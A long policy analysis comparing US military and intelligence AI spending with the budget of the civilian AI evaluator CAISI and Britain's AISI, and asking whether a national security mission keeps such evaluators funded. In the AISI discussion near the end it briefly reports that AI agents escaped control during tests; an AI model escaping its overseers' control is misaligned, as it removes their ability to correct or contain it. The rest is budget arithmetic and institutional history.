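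The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The center helps military contractors and the operators of national security systems use AI safely, and it looks for ways foreign governments might attack or steal American AI. The center and partner agencies in allied countries have published guidance on running AI systems securely and protecting the data that goes into them.

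Some of the center's work is similar to CAISI's. In October 2024 President Biden told the NSA to use the center to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI models could make cyberattacks easier. Two months later Congress put the center into law in the intelligence authorization act for FY2025, which it has not yet done for CAISI. The NSA does not publish the center's budget or number of employees. The law doesn't show how large the center is either, since a unit with 20 employees could meet its requirements as well as one with 200.

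In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, announced a competition for data-labeling work worth up to about $700 million over several years. Labelers mark objects such as aircraft and buildings in images so that AI models learn to recognize them. Labeling is only one cost of building such a system, so the announcement is good evidence that the agency expected to spend heavily on AI.

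The $700 million is a ceiling, and a contract announcement does not normally show how much the national and military programs each contribute. Adding up similar announcements would miss classified contracts and software the agencies write themselves, and would include money they may never spend.

In 2013 The Washington Post published parts of that year's classified intelligence budget, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The NSA had $10.8 billion of the $52.6 billion total, about a fifth. The same share of the FY2027 national request would be nearly $17 billion, but there is no reason to assume the share has stayed the same for 14 years, and the figure would not show how much the NSA spends on AI.

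Any estimate of AI's share of the national request would also be a guess. One percent would be $819 million, and 5 percent would be $4.1 billion. Public documents do not favor either figure, but they do indicate that several intelligence agencies pay for AI, at least one planned a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the NSA has a legal mandate to work on AI security.

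## The size of the gap on comparable terms

The Pentagon's AI money ranges from slightly less than CAISI's budget to thousands of times as much, depending on what one counts. The easiest ratio to calculate is 1,340, based on the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for "AI and autonomy" in FY2026 and CAISI's $10 million for the same year. But that compares a request with a ceiling that Congress enacted. The request was also mostly for drones, and counting only the parts that are clearly software or AI lowers the ratio to about 140.

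### Matching requests with requests

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in FY2026, about 23 times as much as CAISI. For FY2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Group and NIST requested $27 million for CAISI, a ratio of about 2,020 (or 1,950 using the $28 million on NIST's slides). Both ratios compare the same two organizations, one year apart, so nearly all of the increase comes from switching from money Congress had provided to money the administration requested.

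Without the reconciliation money, the Group's request is $1 billion, or 37 times CAISI's. The requests also cover different periods. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the Group would have up to five years to spend the reconciliation money, but could spend it in two. If the Group spread it over five years, it would have about $11.7 billion a year, including the regular $1 billion, or 430 times CAISI's request. Over two years, on the same basis, it would have 1,030 times CAISI's request each year.

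FY2026 was also a low starting point. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon had requested $500 million in FY2025 for Replicator, the Group's predecessor. The FY2027 request, however, was exceptionally large. Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish news report, compares it with the $57.2 billion the Pentagon wanted for the whole Marine Corps.

The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed the law. All of the Group's FY2026 funding came from that law. If the Group committed its money at the same rate, it had committed about $113 million, or 11 times CAISI's appropriation.

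Among the proposals now before Congress, the Senate draft includes an additional $3 billion for the Group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, while the House committee would allow CAISI up to $15 million. The first amount is 200 times the second, although they come from different chambers and neither is law.

### Four levels of comparison

The table shows the ratio of Pentagon money to civilian money at four levels, from whole budgets down to AI testing. The first column of results uses the money Congress provided for FY2026, including reconciliation money. The other two use the FY2027 request, first without reconciliation money and then with it.

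| What is compared | FY2026, provided | FY2027, regular request | FY2027, request with reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budgets: Pentagon and NIST | $1.06 trillion to $1.18 billion: about 890 | $1.15 trillion to $854 million: about 1,350 | $1.5 trillion to $854 million: about 1,760 |
| All AI and autonomy: Pentagon and CAISI | $2.35 billion to $10 million: 235 | $2.46 billion to $27 million: 91 | $105 billion to $27 million: about 3,900 |
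| General-purpose AI: Pentagon and CAISI | $1.12 billion to $10 million: 112 | $1.46 billion to $27 million: 54 | $48 billion to $27 million: about 1,780 |
| Testing of AI: Pentagon and CAISI | $8.9 million to $10 million: 0.9 (FY2025) | No separate Pentagon figure | No separate Pentagon figure |

For whole budgets, the Pentagon is best compared with NIST, because CAISI is only a small unit within NIST. The Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request for FY2027 is 42 percent above current levels (Edwards 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*), which implies about $1.06 trillion for FY2026. UA.News puts the regular part of the request at $1.15 trillion. The NIST figures exclude earmarks. The ratio of Pentagon to NIST funding rises partly because the administration wants to cut NIST by 28 percent, so it would rise even if the defense budget stayed flat.

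The figures for "all AI and autonomy" use the six Pentagon research lines traced earlier. The last column also includes the $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy." The FY2026 and regular FY2027 figures are too low because the armed services also buy drones and software through budget lines that don't mention AI. The last column's figure is too high because the $102.5 billion includes leased sites, shipping and training.

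General-purpose AI here means data systems, shared AI tools and computing that many military offices could use. It covers Alpha-1, Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, the Chief Digital and AI Office's demonstrations and the three Army AI lines. The last column adds $500 million for Alpha-1 and the $46 billion infrastructure request. Because this level excludes drones, it is the best available measure of Pentagon spending on the kind of technology CAISI examines.

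The gap would narrow in regular funding for AI tools. The administration's FY2027 request for these Pentagon lines is 70 percent above their regular FY2026 appropriation, while its request for CAISI is 170 percent above CAISI's ceiling, although from a tiny base. The ratio of 1,780 comes almost entirely from the infrastructure request.

Most of the Pentagon's AI testing is now inside larger programs, so the ratio of 0.9 at the testing level doesn't mean that it spends less than CAISI on this work. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had $336.1 million in FY2026, 34 times CAISI's budget, but it tests all kinds of weapons. Under the FY2027 request, its budget would fall to about four times CAISI's.

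Adding the Department of Energy would not change the comparison much. The one-time $115 million for AI at the nuclear weapons agency is 11.5 times CAISI's annual budget, and the $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office is 44 times CAISI's request. The table omits the intelligence agencies because they publish no AI total.

### Britain's ratio, and AISI against CAISI

British figures allow only a rough comparison between defense AI and safety testing. The Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion for its digital targeting web by 2027. AISI's budgets for 2025/26 and 2026/27 total £129 million, so the military program is about eight times as large over roughly the same period. The true ratio could be lower, because AI is only one part of the targeting web, or higher, because Britain has many other military AI projects. In the October 2026 budget, the Army's £400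 million for drones was 3.3 times the increase in AISI's funding.

Comparing AISI with CAISI requires an exchange rate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would then be about $80 million. AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 is £60 million, so the implied rate is $1.33 to the pound. All conversions here use that rate, which is a working figure and not a market quotation. A change of five cents would move the current year's ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's by 0.3.

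| AISI | CAISI | AISI's budget as a multiple of CAISI's |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26: £69 million ($92 million) | FY2026: $10 million | 9.2 |
| 2026/27: £60 million ($80 million) | FY2026: $10 million | 8.0 |
| 2026/27: £60 million ($80 million) | FY2027 request: $27 million | 3.0 |
| 2027/28, if the extra £120 million arrives evenly over three years: £100 million ($133 million) | FY2027 request: $27 million | 4.9 |

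Published ratios differ mainly because they are based on different budgets. Transformer's "almost six times" comes from dividing AISI's original £66 million for 2025/26 by a CAISI budget of $15 million that includes the technology loan. Without the loan, the same £66 million is nearly nine times CAISI's budget.

The gap is wider relative to each government's total spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does. That figure looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so Britain's £66 million corresponds to about $355 million in the United States. The Institute may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Even the lower figure is 35 times CAISI's appropriation.

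### What a large ratio leaves open

The ratios show which work the government has chosen to do on a large scale, but not whether CAISI has enough money, because the costs of buying drones and evaluating models grow for different reasons. An army that wants twice as many drones has to pay for nearly twice as many airframes, engines and batteries. But a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs the same to write whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do. The cost of evaluation depends mostly on the number of models and kinds of harm, the difficulty of the tasks and how certain the answer has to be.

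An evaluator with all the money it needs could still have a budget hundreds of times smaller than the military's AI budget. If Congress cancelled the drone program, the ratio would shrink, but CAISI couldn't run any more tests. The ratio is still somewhat relevant, because a government that relies on AI in more places has more to lose from an undetected flaw. That is a reason to test more, but the ratio doesn't show how much the testing would cost.

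The same caution applies to the comparisons advocates like to use. The Institute for Progress points out that its proposed budget for CAISI would be about the price of one F-35 fighter, or a little under an hour of the Pentagon's spending. That is good evidence that the government can afford the money, but deciding whether CAISI needs it requires calculating what its work would cost.

### Two proposals for a larger center

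The Institute for Progress drew up two possible budgets for CAISI by listing the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it and estimating how many people each would take. It spoke to members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as AISI.

A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do some research on foreign AI. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or to help set up a network for banks and utilities to report AI-enabled attacks. An "equipped" center, at $84 million, could do all of this and test more models more often.

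The $27 million request almost exactly matches the price of the limited version. The Institute argues that this is no longer enough, because NIST prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

Staff account for most of the $84 million. The Institute assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. That is 15 to 36 percent more than NIST plans to pay most of its new AI specialists. The Institute then multiplies the salary by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's accounts, to cover benefits, facilities and other internal costs, which brings the estimate to about $350,000 a year for each employee.

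Developing evaluations and standards is the largest of the four areas of work, at $24.6 million. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments $10.2 million, and bringing outside experts and ideas into government $3.5 million. The four total $52 million, enough for about 149 people. The rest is for support staff, a 10 percent buffer for other overhead, and allowances for contractors (10 percent of personnel costs) and computing (8 percent).

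The published percentages don't quite account for the $84 million total. Working backward from it gives about $7.1 million for contractors, $5.7 million for computing and $6.5 million for the overhead buffer. This leaves $12.7 million for leadership and support, or 36 people at $350,000 each. That is one for every four people in the main teams, whereas the Institute describes one for every six to ten. At one for every ten, the total would be about $74 million, roughly $10 million below the estimate.

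One of its assumptions works in the other direction. The Institute expects most evaluation suites to last for many years without major changes, which would free the people who wrote them for other work. That seems optimistic for tests of dangerous abilities. If CAISI had to replace its hardest tasks every year or two, much of the $24.6 million would be an ongoing cost.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious body called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Obernolte's figure of $100 million falls within the annual range. The proposed center would test models and pay for safety research, but its director would also advise the president and the National Security Council during AI emergencies.

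The setup cost comes mainly from the security that CAISI+ would need. Some tests require a model's weights, and an evaluator that holds the weights of the best American models becomes a target for foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by a foreign state. The computer inside could be fairly small, with 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. Even at an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 512 chips would cost $25.6 million, a sixth of the lowest setup estimate.

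The Federation suggests that CAISI use the Department of Energy's classified computers at first. If this worked well, CAISI might not need its own building for some time. It would still have to share the computers with the department's other users, and some developers might refuse to hand over weights until they trusted the security.

Both proposals come from organizations that want CAISI to grow, and both include the cost of work beyond testing. A critic could accept every salary in them and still reject the totals by arguing that CAISI doesn't need an emergency office or a large international standards team. A narrower example avoids part of that disagreement.

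### A worked budget

This estimate is for a hypothetical evaluator with 100 technical staff, which is near the lower end of the CAISI+ range and similar to AISI's reported size. The evaluator tests 20 frontier models a year and does no crisis management. The estimate uses the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee and its overhead and contracting percentages, with one support employee for about every eight technical staff. The computing prices are assumptions.

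| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 people at $350,000 | $35.0 million |
| Leadership and support | 12 people at $350,000 | $4.2 million |
| Other overhead | 10 percent of the $39.2 million above | $3.9 million |
| Contractors and grants | 10 percent of the $43.1 million above | $4.3 million |
| Long agent tests | 10,000 runs at $500 | $5.0 million |
| Chips for open-weight models | 64 chips, all year, at $3 an hour each | $1.7 million |
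| Total | | $54.1 million |

The 10,000 agent runs come from 20 models each attempting 50 long tasks, with ten attempts per task. Repetition matters because an agent can fail a task once and complete it the next time. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate for a single task, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but the average over all 50 tasks is much more precise.

The $500 price assumes that one run uses 100 million tokens at $5 per million. Computing then costs $6.7 million, or about 15 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, compared with 8 percent in the Institute for Progress's estimate. The Institute also notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or the question was faulty. Spending an hour on each run would keep about six employees busy all year.

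The length of the agent runs is the most uncertain part of the budget. If future tasks need a billion tokens per run, the agent tests would cost $50 million and the total would rise to $99 million. If developers gave the evaluator free access to their models, as they might during pre-release testing, the total would fall to about $49 million, but the evaluator would then depend on them for access it could not afford to buy.

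Paying 20 of the technical staff an extra $200,000 a year each, to compete with AI companies, would raise costs by only $4 million, or about 7 percent. Federal pay limits are probably a bigger obstacle to such raises than the cost.

With 50 technical staff instead of 100 and the same tests, the budget would be about $30 million, close to the $27 million request. CAISI now has $10 million. If it spent $2 million of that on computing, the remaining $8 million would pay for about 17 technical staff at these rates, and they would have to cover everything from cyberattacks to Chinese models. CAISI can employ somewhat more people because NIST pays less, and the national laboratories contribute specialists from their own budgets, but neither advantage makes up for most of the roughly $20 million difference.

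## Whether a national security mission makes a budget last

CAISI's supporters want it to do far more than $10 million a year can pay for, and some people in Washington think closer ties to national security and the White House would bring in the money. ABC News, in a story about CAISI staff informally reporting to a White House office, reports the argument that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, though critics worry about its independence.

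The argument that a security mission leads to a lasting budget has four premises:

1. Legislators are readier to pay for work that has a security purpose.
2. Security budgets are steadier than civilian ones.
3. That steadiness reaches the small units that test AI, as well as the large departments around them.
4. No other way of paying for an evaluator is as reliable.

Supporters usually defend one part of this argument at a time. Peter Kyle, the science secretary who renamed AISI, called keeping citizens safe the main job of any government, which is close to the first premise. In the United States, Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department because they worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy also already has national security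 resources that CAISI could use.

Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, relies more on legislation. MeriTalk reported that in January 2026 he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create its own agency and said the government needed something with a long-term mission. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects change to come in short bursts, after "some scary thing happens." If he is right, an evaluator's funding depends more on recent events than on its mission.

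### What counts as a lasting budget

A durable budget must keep at least 90 percent of its purchasing power over three or more annual budgets and continue after a change of government. The government must also actually provide the money, and the unit must be able to use it for the intended work.

The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, but most of the cases below are far from it. None of the three tests measures whether a budget is large enough, so CAISI could pass them all and still be unable to test most frontier models properly.

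### CAISI and AISI after their turn to security

CAISI's requested increase is the best recent evidence for the argument. The administration wants to cut NIST's budget by 28 percent, excluding earmarks, but raise the center's from $11 million to $28 million, by Gates and Szakal's count, or $27 million, according to NIST's written submission. NIST's reasons include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and examining Chinese models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is also in the Commerce Department and enforces export controls, is a similar case. It had $235 million in FY2026, and the administration wants to add $215 million, MeriTalk reports. Part of that would pay for agents to investigate the theft of American technology.

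These are the administration's requests, however, and the first premise is about legislators. A bill from House appropriators gives that premise some support, because it would raise CAISI's funding ceiling by half, to $15 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory budget by 14 percent.

The Commerce Department renamed the center CAISI in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Seven months later, when Congress had its first chance to fund the new mission, it directed NIST to evaluate Chinese AI but kept CAISI's funding flat at $10 million.

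It is also hard to say how far security explains the FY2027 request. NIST's slides put innovation and American market dominance ahead of threat testing. At the January hearing, Kratsios said CAISI should above all focus on what NIST is good at, by which he meant technical standards.

Britain's AISI received its four-year settlement four months after changing its name, but the science department also published figures covering the same four years for its other research programs, including ones with no connection to security. AISI's annual budget fell, while most of the other programs received cash increases.

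The name change may not have altered AISI's mission much. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The announcement included a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but no budget figure. AISI, under its old name, had already survived Labour's replacement of the Conservatives in government in July 2024.

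### The cuts to CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is harder to reconcile with the argument that a national security mission makes a budget last. It protects federal networks and helps companies defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Its mission and its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, are both about security.

For FY2026 the administration proposed to cut CISA's budget by about $491 million, or 17 percent, though other reports put the cut at $495 million. A House subcommittee approved a cut of $134 million in June 2025, according to MeriTalk. The final agreement in January 2026 gave the agency $2.6 billion. That was $268 million less than in FY2025 and $227 million more than the administration proposed, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' bill summary, *Homeland Security*.

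Congress treated the civilian science agencies better that year, although the administration wanted deeper cuts to most of them. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* and MeriTalk report most of the figures in this table.

| Agency | Change requested for FY2026 | Change Congress made |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | −57% | −4% |
| NASA | −24% | −2% |
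| Department of Energy, Office of Science | A cut of more than $1 billion | +2% |
| NIST, without earmarks | −28% | +2% |
| CISA | −17% | −9% |

Congress reversed about 93 percent of the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation but only 46 percent of the one to CISA. These figures cover a single year, and CISA had an unusual political problem because Republicans accused it of censorship over its work against election misinformation. The administration's FY2027 budget summary repeats the charge and promises to return the agency to its "core mission."

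A defender of the argument could reply that CISA lost money for straying from security. Mark Amodei, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for CISA, comes close to saying this in *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*. He believes the agency went beyond the authority Congress gave it. However, the proposed cuts go well beyond election work. The FY2027 request would eliminate 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. It would remove 120 of the 145 positions in the division that manages voluntary partnerships with companies and foreign governments. CAISI depends on the same kind of voluntary cooperation to get access to AI models.

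CISA's staff had already shrunk before Congress settled the agency's FY2026 budget. It had 2,389 employees in January 2026, and by April it had nearly 1,000 fewer than a year earlier, a drop of roughly three in ten. Congress tried to stop the decline in the January agreement, which set aside $20 million for hiring in five programs, including threat hunting and vulnerability management, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reports that the agreement also required CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties.

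CISA then had to wait for its money because a dispute over immigration enforcement kept the Senate from passing the homeland security bill. The department shut down for 75 days. The final law, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7147* (2026), came at the end of April, seven months into the fiscal year, and kept the amounts from the January agreement except for immigration enforcement and the Border Patrol. NIST had received its full-year budget in January. An AI evaluator in the same department as CISA would have had to wait too.

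Further cuts are likely. The administration's FY2027 budget summary proposes cutting another $707 million from CISA, although the budget appendix implies a cut of about $360 million and the agency's own documents give $386 million. In June 2026, the House committee approved a cut of roughly 10 percent, according to Representative Ed Case, a Democrat who voted against the bill (Maui Now, *Case votes against DHS spending bill*, 2026).

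The Pentagon's budget as a whole has been much safer. Congress gave the military $838.7 billion in the regular FY2026 defense bill, $8.4 billion more than the Pentagon requested, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs FY26 Funding Package to End Partial Shutdown*. But the defense budget fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, as the Cold War ended.

### The Pentagon's testers and Replicator

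Even a large, stable department can cut its testing staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 45. The number of civilians would fall from 82 to 30, according to DefenseScoop. Military Times (2025) reported that Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery.

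Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). That would have been 86 percent of the office's $348.7 million budget for FY2025. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited a press report from the time of the order that put the cut at 80 percent.

Congress did not make that cut in the regular FY2026 bill, which gave the office $336.1 million, only 4 percent less than the year before. The office still lost about half its staff. Hegseth had also ended its authority to hire contractors, who had often supplied expertise that its own staff lacked, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The office therefore had almost as much money but fewer people to check the military's tests. The FY2027 request would cut its budget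 by two-thirds.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. Some of the lost positions were for specialists who assess individual weapons programs.

The people who control a tester's budget often have reason to want less testing. A bad result can delay a weapon or embarrass the officials who bought it, and a department under pressure to buy faster may see testing as an obstacle. An AI evaluator inside a department trying to adopt AI quickly could face the same problem. Legal duties offer some protection. Hegseth told the office to keep its "core statutory function," so the law prevented him from abolishing it, but the law does not guarantee the office enough staff to do its job well.

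The Pentagon's Replicator drone program shows that a security purpose can outlast the program that pursues it, though Replicator was not a testing program. The Pentagon started it in 2023 to counter China. It had no budget line of its own, so officials repeatedly had to take money from other programs, according to the Defense One opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. Some of the drones did not work well or cost too much to make in large numbers, and members of Congress objected that they could not see the long-term costs. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

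The military's interest in drones grew after that, but all of the new group's FY2026 money came from a one-time law, and almost all of its very large FY2027 request depends on another. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thinks Congress is "out of time" to pass it, according to a headline in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. An AI evaluator could end the same way, with its work assigned to a new office that has different staff and no settled budget.

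### Preparedness money after 2001

Public health preparedness offers a longer record of what happens to money that Congress provides after a scare. Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had been giving state and local health departments less than $100 million a year to prepare for bioterrorism. Congress provided about $940 million for this work in FY2002.

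The grants paid for epidemiologists, laboratories and plans to distribute medicine in an emergency, all of which cost money every year. By FY2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began, annual funding had fallen to about $675 million. That is a cut of 28 percent in cash. Consumer prices had risen by about 44 percent, so the grants had lost half their value:

$675 million ÷ ($940 million × 1.44) = 0.50

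A companion program for hospitals fell even faster, from about $515 million in FY2004 to about $255 million in FY2014.

Congress did spend heavily when new diseases appeared, providing about $5.4 billion in emergency money for the Ebola outbreak in December 2014. But emergency money usually arrives late. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, CDC took about $44 million from the state preparedness grants to start its response while Congress was still arguing over an emergency bill.

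Congress also tried funding preparedness years in advance. In 2003 it set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a program to buy vaccines and treatments against biological and other attacks. This gave drug companies some assurance that the government would be able to buy their products. Congress later moved a substantial part of the money to other health programs, so even a ten-year appropriation was not fully secure.

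This history supports the claim that legislators are more willing to spend when they fear an attack. Even after the cuts, the state grants were several times as large as before 2001, and they continued through every change of president. But they lost value because years without an attack made the work seem less urgent and Congress did not raise the grants to keep up with inflation. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if its tests help prevent a disaster, because it would then have no disaster to cite when asking for money.

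### The closing of the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment is the best historical example for people who doubt that a civilian body can last. Congress created it by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent employees and a budget of about $22 million, and it had written hundreds of reports.

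Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 election and promised to cut Congress's own spending. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. This saved only about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. The office had no department to defend it, and few voters would have noticed its closure.

But the office also studied security questions, including missile defense and nuclear proliferation. A paper it published in 1984 concluded that a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. This angered supporters of President Reagan's missile defense program, some of whom still held it against the office a decade later.

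Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists legally but has no money or staff. A 2019 House proposal to revive it with $6 million did not become law. H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI, would give the center the same kind of legal basis, so a future Congress could stop funding it without repealing the law.

### How the cases score

| Case | Value | Survival | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
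| CAISI, FY2024–FY2026 | Pass: flat in cash, about 5 percent lost to inflation | Pass | Unclear: Congress set only a maximum for FY2026 |
| AISI, 2025/26–2029/30 | Fail under the original plan; pass if the extra £120 million arrives | Pass | Unclear: the published figures are budgets, not spending |
| CISA, FY2025–FY2026 | Fail: 9 percent cash cut in one year | Partial: the agency remains, with far fewer staff | Partial: full-year money came seven months late |
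| Pentagon test office, FY2025–FY2026 | Too early: 4 percent cash cut so far, two-thirds proposed | Partial: about half the staff left | Fail: too few people to do the same work |
| Replicator, 2023–2025 | Fail | Fail | Partial: it relied on money from other programs |
| Preparedness grants, FY2002–FY2020 | Fail: half the value lost | Pass | Mostly pass |
| Office of Technology Assessment, to 1995 | Fail: no funding after 1995 | Fail: closed by a new majority | Pass until it closed |

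None of the cases clearly passes all three tests. CAISI has one of the best records, even though it is very short of money, because Congress has given it the same small sum every year, before and after it turned to security. If the sum stays at $10 million, inflation will take its real value below the 90 percent line in about FY2028.

### Other explanations for the money

AISI's budget history helps to separate, roughly, the effect of its security mission from other causes. It took its new name in February 2025, and the next budget plan cut its funding. The name and mission were the same in October 2026, when the Treasury announced an extra £120 million. In between, AI models had become much better at cyberattacks, and agents had escaped control during tests. These developments explain the increase better than the change of name does. The emergency over flaws in the PHP programming language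 probably had little effect on the amount, since it came only two days before the announcement.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave CAISI many new tasks, is a more likely cause of the center's requested increase than the incidents of 2026, because NIST prepared the request before most of those incidents. Obernolte had also proposed $100 million for CAISI before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the attack only gave him another reason to support that figure.

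CAISI also has support in both parties. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously, and both its chairman and its senior Democrat favored more money. This may protect the center better than its security work does, since CISA had a stronger security mission but lost the trust of many Republicans. British ministers seem to have seen a similar danger. When they renamed AISI, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

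Industry support matters too. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and software companies joined the April 2026 letter to House appropriators. AI companies can use a government test to reassure customers, and some may hope that voluntary testing will make stricter rules less likely. Their support could weaken if CAISI's findings delayed their products.

Another possible explanation is the length of the budget cycle. AISI's four-year settlement lets it plan further ahead than CAISI. The Pentagon normally has two years to commit research money and three years for most equipment. But Congress still decides on new money every year, and NIST's research account can also carry unspent money forward.

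### Which premises survive

A security purpose sometimes makes legislators more willing to spend. Congress funded preparedness generously right after the anthrax attacks, and House appropriators are offering CAISI more money while cutting the laboratories around it. But a security purpose did not bring CAISI an increase for FY2026 or protect CISA from a cut. It seems to help most when a threat is recent and the agency has not become a partisan target.

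In most years, the military as a whole has a steadier budget than agencies without a security mission, but some other security agencies, such as CISA, do not.

Little evidence supports the claim that testing offices share this steadiness. The Pentagon's test office lost half its staff while the department's total budget was growing. The NSA's AI Security Center could be an exception, but its budget is secret, so nobody outside the government can check. This claim is the most important premise for CAISI, because moving it to a richer department would not help much if that department could then cut its staff.

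The cases also don't show that a security mission is the most reliable way to fund an evaluator. In FY2026 NIST and the National Science Foundation kept more of their money than CISA did. The fate of the Office of Technology Assessment is a warning about civilian bodies, but it shows only that one way of funding a civilian adviser failed. It isn't evidence about other ways, such as fees from AI companies.

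Defenders of the argument can best reply that a security mission kept CAISI open. The Trump administration opposed much of its predecessor's AI policy when it took office, and it dropped the word "safety" from the center's name. It could easily have closed the center, which had no basis in statute. Instead it gave CAISI security work and later asked to more than double its funding while shrinking most of NIST's other programs. On this view, the flat $10 million for FY2026 was a success, because the center would probably have received nothing otherwise. Defenders can add that agencies plan their budgets more than a year ahead, so FY2027 is the first year in which the new mission could have shaped the request from the start.

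This reply is plausible and the timing fits, but it is hard to test because nobody knows what the administration would have done with a center that kept its old mission. Even if the reply is right, it explains why CAISI survived one change of government but doesn't show that its budget would last through the next. The final FY2027 appropriation will be better evidence. If Congress gives CAISI much more than $10 million while holding down spending on the rest of NIST, the case for a security mission will be stronger. The incidents of 2026 will still make it hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the mission.

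## Who directs an evaluator whose work counts as national security

While Congress argued over CAISI's budget in 2026, officials outside the Commerce Department took over many of the decisions about its work. Most of those officials had no control over the center's funding.

### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months.

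The Commerce Department described a change of plan. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked another director while Burns was still completing his onboarding, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Both accounts could be true if the White House objected and the department then found a replacement.

Burns's previous job raised a legitimate concern. Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, and Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models CAISI most needed to examine. But the usual remedy is for the official to step aside from those matters, and a center that needs people who understand frontier models will often have to hire them from the companies that build them.

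His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Office of Naval Research, led defense programs at the White House science office and run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After Fall resigned, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, ran CAISI as well as the rest of the agency, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). CAISI therefore had three heads between 20 April and 20 July.

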